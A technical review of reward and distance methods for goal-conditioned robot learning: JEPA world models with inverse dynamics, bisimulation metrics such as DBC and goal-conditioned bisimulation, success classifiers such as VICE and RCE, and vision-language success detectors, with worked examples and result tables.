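Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) used it in *Sensorimotor World Models* (SMWM) to train a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA is a model that predicts the next latent without rebuilding the image. Trained on that alone, it can collapse, meaning that it gives every image the same latent, which is easy to predict and useless. SMWM prevents this by minimising

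‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ ‖â_t − a_t‖²

where ẑ_{t+1} is the predicted latent and â_t is the action inferred from z_t and z_{t+1}. If every latent were the same, the second term would stay high.

In one test, each image showed one dot that the action moved and another that moved at random. The latents varied in only two directions, enough to encode the controlled dot's position, and did not encode the random dot. Encoding the random dot would increase the first loss term, because its next position is unpredictable, and wouldn't reduce the second, because it provides no information about the action. In the notation above, B disappears because the encoder leaves out the distractor.

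In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) divide the latent into a controllable part of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part of 64. They train the controllable part to reveal the action and the uncontrollable part not to. The planner measures distance to the goal using only the controllable part.

They tested this with two coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image and never covered the task area. The tasks were Reacher, where a two-part arm has to match a pose; Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block; and Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. The baselines were SMWM and LeWorldModel (LeWM), a JEPA without inverse dynamics, which a later section covers. All the models trained on images with such rectangles.

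| Task | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Push-T | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Cube | 42% | 84% | 85% |
| TwoRoom | 33% | 98% | 95% |

Inverse dynamics accounts for most of the improvement. Splitting the latent made a clear difference only in Reacher, where the arm is thin and covers few pixels. The split mattered more as the number of rectangles increased. With 64 rectangles in Push-T, SMWM's success fell to 27% and CF-JEPA's to 57%. This robustness came with worse results in clean scenes, where CF-JEPA reached 61% on Reacher and 78% on Push-T, compared with 86% and 96% in LeWM's published results.

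The formula √(a² + B²) does not fully explain LeWM's failures. In Reacher, a measure of how many directions its latents used fell from 48.2 to 2.2 when the rectangles appeared, and a decoder could no longer recover the arm from the latents. The rectangles had removed the task part, *a*, from the latent as well as adding to the distance.

Inverse-dynamics training can improve a latent distance even when the encoder discards no information. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) use an invertible encoder, so the whole image can be recovered from its latents. Planning with Euclidean distance in this latent space succeeded in 86% of Push-T trials with inverse-dynamics training and 34% without it. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large. Keeping all the information in an image evidently doesn't ensure that task-relevant differences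 dominate the distance.

*Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) infers the action only from the change in the latent, z_{t+1} − z_t. If the network also receives the two latents themselves, it may infer the action from just one of them without representing the movement. Delta-JEPA beat LeWM on all four tasks, by margins from 1.5 points in Reacher to 25 points in TwoRoom.

### Objects the robot has not touched

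An encoder trained to identify the robot's actions can fail to represent the object that the task is about. While the arm moves freely towards a block, the arm's movement is enough to identify the action. The robot can't move the block until it touches it, so until then encoding the block's position doesn't help, just as encoding the background doesn't.

The evidence comes mostly from Push-T, where the agent controls the block only by touching it. Ivashkov and colleagues measured how well a linear formula could recover true positions from the latents, with 1 as a perfect score. SMWM scored 0.993 for the agent's position, against 0.954 for LeWM's method, but only 0.664 for the block's orientation, against 0.931. A more flexible formula raised SMWM's orientation score to 0.882, so its latents did contain some of the missing information, but in a form that a simple distance may not use well.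 In Cube, where the gripper can carry the object, SMWM's latents encoded the cube's position almost perfectly.

Latent distances depend on how much weight each piece of information gets, as well as on what information the latents contain. In SMWM's Push-T latents, the two directions with the most variation encode the agent's position, while the block is encoded in directions with less variation. Euclidean distance therefore gives the agent more weight than the block. SMORL and LEXA tried to correct this imbalance, but SMWM's remedy for distracting backgrounds reintroduces it.

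CF-JEPA succeeded more often on Push-T with moving rectangles in the scene (87%) than without them (78%). Byrd and colleagues suggest that, without a distractor to encode, the uncontrollable half of the latent, which CF-JEPA's distance ignores, filled with information about the block. In support, they found that the controllable half encoded the block's position and angle better after training with rectangles.

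Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, trained an encoder to pick the true action from a set of alternatives. It beat LeWM by 12.6 points in Cube but lost by 6.5 in Push-T. They attribute the loss to the low weight that this training gives to objects the robot controls only weakly. In a harder scene with a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube, it reached 80% against LeWM's 58%. LeWM did only slightly better there than random actions, which succeeded in about 52% of trials.

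Delta-JEPA beat LeWM in Push-T, 89.1% to 84.5%, so the weakness is not inevitable. Delta-JEPA infers five successive actions from the total change over five steps, which may give the block more time to move. But LeWM's score on this task ranges from 84.5% to 96% between papers, so small differences are weak evidence.

An encoder trained with inverse dynamics could also capture distractors that happen to correlate with the actions, as Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge. If a lamp in the training recordings flashed whenever the arm moved left, for example, it would help to identify the action. The arm's shadow would also be hard to exclude, because it actually depends on the actions.

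The comparison with the goal image still produces errors even when the encoder is good and the predictions are perfect. Li and colleagues gave their system 50 candidate action sequences for placing a mug on a plate and had it choose one by latent distance. Its choices succeeded in 46% of scenes. The success rate rose only to 54% when they replaced its predictions with images of what each sequence actually led to. Some sequences put the mug on the plate but ended with a view unlike the goal image.

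### Moved cameras

Training an encoder with inverse dynamics doesn't directly teach it to ignore a change in camera position between the goal image and the task, because the camera stays still during each recorded step. An encoder can learn to ignore viewpoint if it trains on videos of the same event from several cameras. *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) did this with videos that two people filmed on handheld smartphones.

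Training compares three frames. The anchor is a frame from one camera. The positive is the frame that the other camera took at the same moment, and the negative comes from the anchor's own camera at a different time. *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) writes the loss as

max( ‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² − ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖² + α, 0 )

where f is the encoder and α is a margin. Let the margin be 1. If the squared distance is 6 to the positive and 4 to the negative, the loss is 3, and training pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. Once the distances are 2 and 5, the loss is 0.

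The negative usually has the same background and viewpoint as the anchor, so the encoder can separate them only by what has happened in the scene. The positive shows the same event against a different background and perhaps in different light, so training also teaches the encoder to ignore these differences. But it learns to ignore only the kinds of variation that the recordings contain, and the method requires synchronised cameras.

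The loss is also less strict near the goal. In the 2023 implementation, negatives are at least 30 time steps from the anchor. Training therefore makes a change of camera produce a smaller latent distance than 30 steps of activity do, but it doesn't ensure that this distance is smaller than the one produced by the last five steps of a task.

There are few direct measurements of how a camera shift changes a goal-image distance. The pixel errors for the shifted photograph of Einstein show the problem for MSE, and the later V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to camera position. The effect may not show up in success rates. In Cube, Byrd and colleagues moved the camera until the robot was out of the picture, and success did not change. The robot in that task accepts target positions for its gripper and computes the joint movements itself, so the planner needs a meaningful goal latent but hardly needs the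 current view. High success in Cube therefore doesn't show that a latent distance tolerates a moved camera.

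## Deep Bisimulation for Control: distances defined by reward and dynamics

An encoder can leave out a person walking past in the background if that person never affects the reward. A bisimulation metric formalizes this idea as a distance that is small when two states yield similar rewards and lead to similar states.

### The metric on a small example

For states *s* and *t* and a fixed policy, the on-policy bisimulation metric is

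d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · W(P(s), P(t))

Here r(s) is the expected reward in *s*, P(s) gives the probabilities of the possible next states, γ is the discount factor, and W is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the next states, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work of moving some sand is its weight times the distance it travels, measured by *d* itself. For example, if *s* leads to A or B with equal probability, *t* always leads to A, and d(A, B) is 2, then half the sand has to travel a distance of 2, so W is 1. If every state has only one possible successor, W is the distance between the two successors.

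Because *d* appears on both sides, the formula has to be solved by repetition, starting from zero for every pair. With γ below 1, the results settle on a single solution. Take a chain of three states, 0 → 1 → 2, where state 2 leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other states give none, and γ is 0.9:

| Round | d(2, 1) | d(1, 0) | d(2, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
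| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Further rounds change nothing. States 0 and 1 have the same reward, but they are 0.9 apart because their successors are 1 apart.

The values of states 2, 1 and 0 are 10, 9 and 8.1, so in this chain the distances equal the differences in value. In general, the difference in value between two states is never larger than their distance. On a longer chain, the distance from a state *n* steps before the rewarded one to the rewarded state is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1, which gives 1, 1.9, 2.71, approaching 10 as *n* grows. The distance to the rewarded state therefore falls with every step along the policy's route, even where the route leads away from the goal to reach a doorway.

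Suppose the chain also has a background lamp that is randomly on or off at each step. Two states with the same position, one with the lamp on and one with it off, have equal rewards, and all their successors share the next position. The distance between them therefore starts at zero and stays there in every round of the calculation. The distances between positions remain 1, 0.9 and 1.9 regardless of the lamp. But if a latent recorded position and lamp as two numbers, switching the lamp would change the Euclidean distance as much as moving one step along the chain.

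### Training an encoder to match the metric

Nobody can list all pairs of camera images, so Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder whose latent distances approximate the metric. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. For two recorded steps *i* and *j*, the encoder's loss is

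( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j) )²

A dynamics model predicts P̂_i, a Gaussian distribution over the next latent, from z_i and the action. W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for Gaussians. If the dimensions are independent, it is √(‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖σ_i − σ_j‖²), where μ and σ are the predicted means and standard deviations.

Suppose the latents of two images are 3 apart because the images have different backgrounds. The rewards are 1 and 0.5, and the predicted next latents have means 1 apart and equal standard deviations. With DBC's discount factor of 0.99, the target distance is |1 − 0.5| + 0.99 × 1 = 1.49, so training moves the two latents closer together.

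Training repeats these steps:

1. Act with the current policy and store the images, action and reward.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps and pair each with a step from a shuffled copy of the batch.
3. Update the policy and value function with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Errors in the value function also adjust the encoder.
4. Update the encoder with the loss above, treating the target distance as fixed.
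5. Train the dynamics model to predict the next latent.

DBC has no decoder, so no reconstruction loss trains its encoder to record the background. It also has no goal image. The task supplies the reward, and the latent serves only as the policy's input.

### Video backgrounds

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk or a cheetah run. With plain backgrounds, SLAC, a method that learns by reconstructing images, generally did best. They then put moving coloured circles behind the robot, and later real videos of people's activities. DBC's performance held up with the circles while other methods began to decline, and it did substantially better than them with the videos.

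One baseline kept DBC's architecture but replaced the bisimulation loss with a reconstruction loss. It also did worse than DBC with video backgrounds, so SLAC's different design cannot fully explain DBC's lead. To check the latents more directly, the researchers averaged ten images whose latents lay close together on a two-dimensional map. In the average, the robot stayed sharp and the backgrounds blurred, as expected if the encoder groups images by the robot's pose.

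DBC also helped in a driving simulator with varying scenery, weather and light. Over 100 test episodes, the car travelled an average of 179 m with DBC, 123 m with SAC without a separate method for learning latents, and 107 m with DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and the next latent. However, DBC's crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's, and the learning curves are based on only three training runs per method.

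### A distance that needs a reward

DBC's solution is circular for an agent with a goal image. RIG used a latent distance because it had no reward, but a bisimulation metric cannot define a distance without a reward.

Using the distance to the goal image as the missing reward would not solve the problem. If the background affects that distance, two states that differ only in background receive different rewards. The metric then assigns them a nonzero distance, as if the background were part of the task.

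A hand-written reward for one task doesn't solve the problem either. An encoder that Zhang and colleagues trained on walking also worked for standing and running, because those rewards depend on the same parts of the state. But they warn that such an encoder would ignore objects the robot might later have to pick up.

### Comparing tasks instead of states

Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the metric over pairs of a state and a goal. Each pair is a task, and two tasks are close if the policy earns similar rewards on them and they lead to similar tasks:

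d(s_i, g_i; s_j, g_j) = |r_i − r_j| + γ · W(P_i, P_j)

The reward is 1 if an action reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Closing a red drawer on the left of the table and closing a blue one on the right can therefore be the same task, although the images look different.

Their method, goal-conditioned bisimulation (GCB), trains two encoders. The first, φ(s, g), describes a pair, with a loss like DBC's that uses recorded next states instead of predicted ones. The second, ψ(s), describes a single image and learns to satisfy

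ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g) − φ(g, g)

The term φ(g, g) stands for a finished task, so the latent difference between start and goal describes what has to change. The agent can apply that description in another scene. For example, a person could show the agent one drawer before and after closing and have it close a different drawer, without a goal image of the second scene.

GCB handles the circularity by using one reward rule for every goal instead of task-specific rewards. It needs this rule only during training. The rule still requires a way to check whether the agent has reached the goal. In these experiments the simulator did this, for example by testing whether the drawer handle was within 0.05 units of its target. On a real robot, a sensor, a person or another network would have to do it. Relabelling could supply some of the signal.

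GCB also doesn't use its distance as a reward or planning cost. The encoders supply the policy's input, and the success signal trains the policy. By the value bound, the L1 distance between φ(s, g) and φ(g, g) should be at least the value still to be gained. It might therefore work as a goal distance, but Hansen-Estruch and colleagues did not test this.

### What goal-conditioned bisimulation achieved

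The tests used a simulated Sawyer arm that had to move a drawer to a given position or press a button. The drawer's place, angle and colour varied, and up to four irrelevant objects lay around it. All methods learned from the same 50,000 recorded steps, which came from a scripted controller with added noise that reached its goal in about 80% of attempts. The agents did not explore. These are the average success rates over five training runs:

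| Test | GCB | VAE | CC-VAE | Pair encoder only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer | 53% | 46% | 44% | 27% |
| Drawer, video background | 45% | 26% | 23% | 26% |
| Button and drawer | 44% | 52% | 45% | 36% |
| Button and drawer, video background | 32% | 12% | 23% | 26% |
| Example from another scene | 40% | 28% | 23% | not tested |
| Example from another scene, video background | 30% | 11% | 10% | not tested |

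CC-VAE is the context-conditioned encoder from CC-RIG. GCB's advantage was largest with video backgrounds. On the button-and-drawer test, the VAE beat GCB with a plain background but lost more than three quarters of its success with a video background. GCB lost about a quarter, so its encoder was more robust but did not fully ignore the video.

The metric alone does not account for GCB's results. The last column shows a direct extension of DBC to pairs, without the single-image encoder, which did worse than GCB on every test that included it. Compositional plan vectors, a baseline that adds and subtracts latents but has no bisimulation loss, also did worse on all six tests. Combining the metric with a single-image encoder seems to matter, although the baselines also used errors in the value function to train their encoders, and GCB did not. When the researchers added this to GCB, it seemed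 to hurt performance slightly.

The definition can treat different tasks as identical. When the reward is 0 or 1 and movements are predictable, the rewards depend only on how many steps the policy needs, so the exact metric would assign a distance of zero between a button five steps from being pressed and a drawer five steps from being closed. A policy given only that description could not distinguish the two tasks. The trained encoders must have kept more information than this, because the policy often completed the right task from an example in another scene. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps strongly affects which tasks count as similar.

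Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban (2026), in *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation*, replace the difference in rewards with the difference in recorded actions:

‖a_i − a_j‖₁ + γ ‖φ(s′_i, g_i) − φ(s′_j, g_j)‖₂

Two tasks are now close if they call for similar sequences of actions, so going left and going right stay apart even when both take five steps. This training needs no reward, which removes the circularity. But Abbasfar and colleagues point out that the resulting distance no longer indicates how much of a task remains, because the same actions can make different amounts of progress from different starting points. They use this distance to learn movement skills that transfer between mazes, and build a separate representation of time from neighbouring states.

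*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) also avoids rewards. It groups states by what the agent can control over many steps, whereas ordinary inverse dynamics covers only a single step.

### Collapse when rewards are rare

A goal-reaching reward is almost always 0. If an agent in the three-state chain has never reached state 2, every reward it has seen is the same. A distance of zero between all states then satisfies the on-policy metric's formula exactly, so the encoder can give every image the same latent.

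*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows that when transitions are deterministic and the distribution of visited states is stationary, the average distance between two visited states equals their average difference in reward divided by (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and only one pair of states in a thousand differs in reward, with a difference of 1, the average distance is 0.01, although the largest possible distance is 10. GCB partly avoided such small distances because its recordings came from a controller that usually succeeded, but an agent that has to find the goal by itself does not have such recordings.

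Their remedy gives the agent an extra reward for reaching states its dynamics model predicts badly, so rewards differ even before the agent finds the goal. It also trains the encoder with inverse dynamics, which prevents collapse as it does in SMWM.

They tested this in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and gets almost no reward until it succeeds. Every method without the extra reward scored near zero. DBC with the extra reward was unstable and also failed. The agent succeeded only when they also limited the size of its latents. Adding inverse dynamics then made learning faster and steadier.

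*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference between observed rewards with the difference between predicted rewards. Its proof that the distances cannot all become zero assumes that the predictions contain random error. That error can keep latents apart, but distances that come from error alone would not track progress.

### Distances that keep growing

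The opposite failure, in which latent distances keep growing, comes from the dynamics model. DBC's target includes the distance between two predicted latents, and its loss doesn't limit that distance. Suppose the model overestimates distances between next latents by 20% and γ is 0.9. Each round then multiplies that part of the distance by 1.08, so the encoder spreads the latents further apart, and the predicted latents spread with them.

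The true metric cannot grow like this, because it never exceeds the largest difference in reward divided by (1 − γ), which is 10 in the chain. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong therefore shrink any latent or prediction that lies outside a ball of that diameter. In a version of the pole-balancing task Cartpole that gives a reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles, DBC's latents grew without limit and learning failed. With the size limit, the latents stayed stable and the agent reached the maximum return.

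The full set of corrections also beat DBC on two harder tasks with camera images, with and without video backgrounds. The gain over SAC, which uses no metric, was small. SAC was slightly better at running the cheetah on a plain background, and the corrected method learned slightly faster with distractions.

### Dependence on the policy

An on-policy metric compares states by what happens under the agent's current policy, so its target changes whenever the policy improves. Zhang and colleagues prove that the distances converge if the policy keeps improving. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that this assumption is too strong, because the policy acts on the encoder's latents and a collapsed encoder can stop it from improving.

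The metric can merge states that the agent needs to distinguish, even under a good policy. Suppose the policy reaches the goal in one step from both a state just left of it and a state just right of it. The two states have the same reward and successor, so the distance between them is zero, even though they require opposite actions. In DBC, the value function also influences the encoder, which may prevent a complete merger because the value function has to predict the result of each action.

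The distance can also depend on the background if the policy does. If the agent in the chain leaves state 1 only when the lamp is on, then state 1 with the lamp on and state 1 with the lamp off are at least 0.9 apart. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that even an optimal policy does not guarantee that the metric ignores irrelevant noise.

The original bisimulation metric avoids these problems by comparing two states under every action and taking the largest difference. It would separate the states on either side of the goal, because a step to the right reaches the goal from only one of them. But finding the largest difference is impractical when actions are continuous, such as the speeds of a robot's joints, so DBC and its successors use distances that depend on the policy.

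### What produces the gains

Luo and colleagues compared SAC and DeepMDP with five methods that learn such metrics, including DBC. They used 34 simulated control tasks and 370 combinations of task and distraction. DBC consistently did worst. RAP, a later metric method, did best on most image tasks, but SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive without a metric loss.

The study credits two other ingredients for much of the success of SimSR, the best method on tasks with numerical readings instead of images. One is self-prediction, which trains the encoder so that a model can predict its next latent. The other is normalisation, which keeps the latents' scale under control. Adding a standard form of normalisation to DeepMDP brought it level with SimSR, as these scores out of 1,000 show:

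| Task with noisy readings | DeepMDP | DeepMDP, normalised | DBC, normalised | SimSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning an object with a finger (hard) | 168 | 926 | 96 | 885 |
| Walker running | 348 | 776 | 343 | 761 |
| Four-legged robot running | 381 | 891 | 291 | 847 |

Scores alone don't show whether an encoder ignores noise, so Luo and colleagues also measured latent distances. They compared the average distance between two observations of the same state with different noise (Pos) and the average distance between two randomly chosen observations (Neg):

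denoising factor = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If Pos is 0.2 and Neg is 1.8, the factor is 0.8. The factor is 1 for a perfect encoder and 0 for one that places noisy copies of a state as far apart as unrelated observations.

In six of the tasks with numerical readings, separate encoders were trained on data from the same kind of agent. Encoders trained only with a metric loss ignored some of the noise, but less than those trained only with self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement.

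DBC also trains a model to predict its next latent, so its lead over reconstruction in the original results may come more from self-prediction and the lack of a decoder than from the metric. The video test was also easier than it looked, since Luo and colleagues found that the greyscale videos common in this research made tasks little harder than a plain background did for SAC and DeepMDP. Coloured videos that the agent had not seen in training were considerably harder, and all the methods struggled with unfamiliar still images.

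The study mostly covers locomotion with task-supplied rewards and does not include GCB. It therefore does not show whether a metric over state-goal pairs adds more than self-prediction does when the agent has a goal image. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) moves closer to that setting by adding a bisimulation encoder to a JEPA and planning in the resulting latent space.

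## VICE: a success classifier instead of a single goal image

Goal-conditioned bisimulation needs a way to check whether the agent has reached its goal. In the experiments described above, the simulator provided this check. A success classifier is a network that learns the check from example outcomes. It takes an image and estimates the probability that the image shows the completed task.

### What one goal image leaves open

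A photograph of a puck on its target records the puck's position, the arm's pose and the lighting, but it does not indicate which of these the task depends on.

Several photographs can show what counts as success if they have only the outcome in common. Suppose a person takes four photographs with the puck on its target, each with the arm in a different place, two with a lamp on and two with it off. The robot then adds images of unfinished states in which the arm and the lamp also vary. Neither the arm nor the lamp distinguishes the two groups, so a classifier trained to tell them apart has to use the puck's position.

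If the lamp is on in all the success photographs and off in all the others, it separates the groups as well as the puck does. It also changes far more pixels, so the classifier may learn to detect only the lamp. A lamp that is on in every image doesn't cause this problem, because it doesn't distinguish the groups.

Some tasks also have more than one correct outcome. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, using success images that showed different slots. The robot usually chose the nearest slot. With a single goal image, it would have to use the slot in the picture even when another was closer.

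### How VICE trains its classifier

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced VICE, which treats the finished task as an event and trains a policy to make that event likely. The user supplies examples of success, which can be images. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a classifier to tell the user's examples (the positives) from the policy's own samples (the negatives).
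3. Compute a reward from the classifier and use it to update the policy.

The classifier has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / ( p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s) )

The policy already provides π(a | s), so the network only has to learn p_θ, which is high for states and actions that resemble the examples. The reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a | s)

If p_θ is 0.6 and the policy chooses the action with probability 0.2, D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. If p_θ is 0.05 with the same policy probability, D is 0.2 and the reward is about −1.39. The term −log π(a | s) raises the reward for actions the policy rarely takes, which keeps the policy's behaviour varied.

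The user also chooses whether the event should happen at every step ("ALL"), as in balancing, or at least once ("ANY"), as in throwing a block at a target. Suppose one attempt has success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at its two steps, and another has 0.5 at both. The first attempt is better under ANY, because its chance of at least one success is 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the second. The second is better under ALL, because its chance of success at both steps is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the first.

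### Why a fixed classifier gets exploited

A simpler method trains the classifier once, before reinforcement learning begins, using images from a randomly moving robot as negatives. These images may never show the arm over the target with the puck off to one side, so the classifier's output for that view is arbitrary. If the output is 0.9, a policy that reaches this state receives almost the full reward, and training reinforces the actions that led there.

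VICE labels these states as negatives as soon as the policy visits them, and the next round of classifier training lowers their score. The policy then has to find other states that resemble the examples.

Once the policy starts to succeed, some of the negatives, which are images from the policy, show the finished task. This lowers the classifier's score for finished states, but they can still rank above unfinished ones. With an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, if all the positives and 40% of the negatives show the finished task, the best output for a finished state is 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 0.71. When all the negatives show it too, the best output is 0.5. An unfinished state should still score near 0 because it never appears among the positives.

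Adding negatives throughout training can also correct for some irrelevant features that the success examples share. If the arm is parked on the left in every success photograph, the policy may learn to park it there without moving the puck. Images of those attempts then become negatives, and the arm's pose no longer distinguishes the success examples from the negatives. But if every success photograph shows a lit lamp that the robot can't switch on, the lamp still distinguishes the two groups, and every state the robot can reach may score poorly.

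Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with the true yes-or-no reward, which is 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. These are the average final distances from the goal over five simulated runs, using the ALL version:

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot, from coordinates | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
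| Pushing, from images and joint readings | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 m from its goal, so it made little progress with the fixed classifier. VICE beat the true reward on two tasks, probably because its classifier's output rises gradually as the robot nears success. Its lead on the four-legged robot is uncertain because results with the true reward varied widely between runs. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the object's true position.

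### Asking a person about selected states

Ten thousand success images are too many for a person to take, and the original VICE also needs millions of practice steps. Singh and colleagues reduced both requirements with VICE-RAQ ("RAQ" stands for "reinforcement learning with active queries"). It trains the policy with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, and draws the classifier's negative examples from that same experience. It also asks a person for labels during training.

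At fixed intervals, the robot selects the image with the highest success score since the last query, and the person answers whether it shows success. Choosing the images the classifier was least sure about worked poorly. A policy exploits false positives, which occur only among images with high scores. VICE-RAQ adds the image to the positives if the answer is yes and otherwise does nothing, because every visited state already counts as a negative.

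The classifier may still switch abruptly from "failure" to "success", which gives the policy almost no guidance before it succeeds. Singh and colleagues smoothed the classifier's output with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. Mixup greatly improved results on two of the three simulated tasks and slightly worsened them on the third, pushing.

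On a physical Sawyer arm, they gave each task 80 success images and tested each trained policy 10 times:

| | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Robot time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Queries without VICE | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE without queries | 0% | 100% | 60% |
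| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ten successes in ten trials don't establish a success rate near 100%, since a policy that succeeds 74% of the time would get this score about once in 20 tests. The scores for queries alone and VICE alone could also change if the experiment were repeated. In simulation, where Singh and colleagues trained each method five times, both succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The fixed classifier's failure on all three tasks is less likely to be due to chance, and it agrees with the simulated results.

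### Predicting future success directly

VICE learns a reward and then a value function from that reward. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, leave out the reward. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the policy will succeed later if it takes action *a* now. Let R = C/(1 − C). With a perfect classifier, R is the discounted probability of future success and satisfies

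R(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(success | s) + γ · E[ R(s′, a′) ]

The agent doesn't know p(success | s), so RCE uses success examples instead. It trains C towards 1 on these examples with weight 1 − γ. For every recorded step, it trains C towards γR′/(1 + γR′) with weight 1 + γR′, where R′ is the current estimate at the next state.

In the three-state chain from the bisimulation section, with γ = 0.9 and state 2 as the success, R is 1 in state 2, 0.9 in state 1 and 0.81 in state 0, which are the values 10, 9 and 8.1 divided by 10. The corresponding outputs of C are 0.50, 0.47 and 0.45. RCE therefore ranks states by how soon the policy will succeed, as a temporal distance does, but its target can be a set of outcomes.

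Eysenbach and colleagues gave RCE 200 success examples for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks. RCE beat every baseline, including VICE, on all seven. On some tasks, such as hammering a nail, no baseline made any progress. The agents in these tests received coordinates, not images.

Three simpler tasks used images. In one, the robot had to reach an object whose size changed between episodes. The robot couldn't change the object's size, so it could never reproduce any of its success images, yet RCE learned the task. In another, the robot had to clear an object off the table, and only RCE made progress. But RCE and its baselines struggled with harder image tasks. RCE's predictions were also poorly calibrated, so an output of R = 0.8 doesn't reliably mean an 80% chance of success.

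Success examples also don't determine how likely each state is to be a success. By Bayes' rule,

p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s)

where p(s) is how often the user visited the state, which the agent doesn't know. RCE assumes that the user visited states as often as they appear in the robot's recordings. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier methods including VICE make the same assumption without stating it.

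They illustrate the risk with a tidying task in which the user mostly fills a high shelf, at eye level, and the robot mostly works near the floor. Suppose the high shelf appears in 80% of the success examples but only 10% of the robot's recordings, and the low shelf appears in 20% of the examples and 40% of the recordings. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 8 for the high shelf and 0.5 for the low shelf, so the high shelf looks 16 times as likely to be a success, although both shelves are equally tidy. They propose planning for the worst possible p(s), which gives more weight to examples that the policy rarely reaches. They argue that RCE approaches this behaviour if it keeps collecting new data.

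### Compared with the distance to one image

| | Distance to one goal image | VICE-RAQ | RCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User supplies | One image per task | 80 images and 25 to 75 answers per task | 200 examples per task |
| Feedback before success | A distance at every step | A score at every step, which can be nearly flat far from success | An estimate of future success, passed back from later states |
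| Unfamiliar states | Errors remain unless the encoder keeps training | Visited states become negatives | Visited states join the training data |
| Trained policy | Many goals | One task | One task |

Using a goal image takes much less work when the task changes often. Once RIG has trained its policy, a new puck position requires only one photograph, while a new VICE-RAQ task requires another set of images and 1.5 to 4 hours of practice. A classifier is more useful for a task that the robot will repeat under varied conditions or can finish in several ways.

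A distance also gives feedback from the first step, but the feedback may be wrong. A classifier that has only learned to separate success from everything else may give two unfinished states almost the same score, even if one is much nearer to success. RCE avoids this in principle, but only after the agent has collected trajectories that reach success.

### General success detectors in 2026

A detector that works for any task would spare the user from collecting examples. Recent detectors are vision-language models, which take a written instruction and a recording of the attempt. (The simpler method of scoring an image by its similarity to a text belongs with the frozen encoders in the next section.)

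*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50, and the best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77.

One source contains only failures, so its results give false-positive rates directly:

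| Detector | Failures judged successful | Mean balanced accuracy on the other sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 27% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 0.77 |
| Guardian | 70% | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | 100% | 0.62 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0% | 0.51 |

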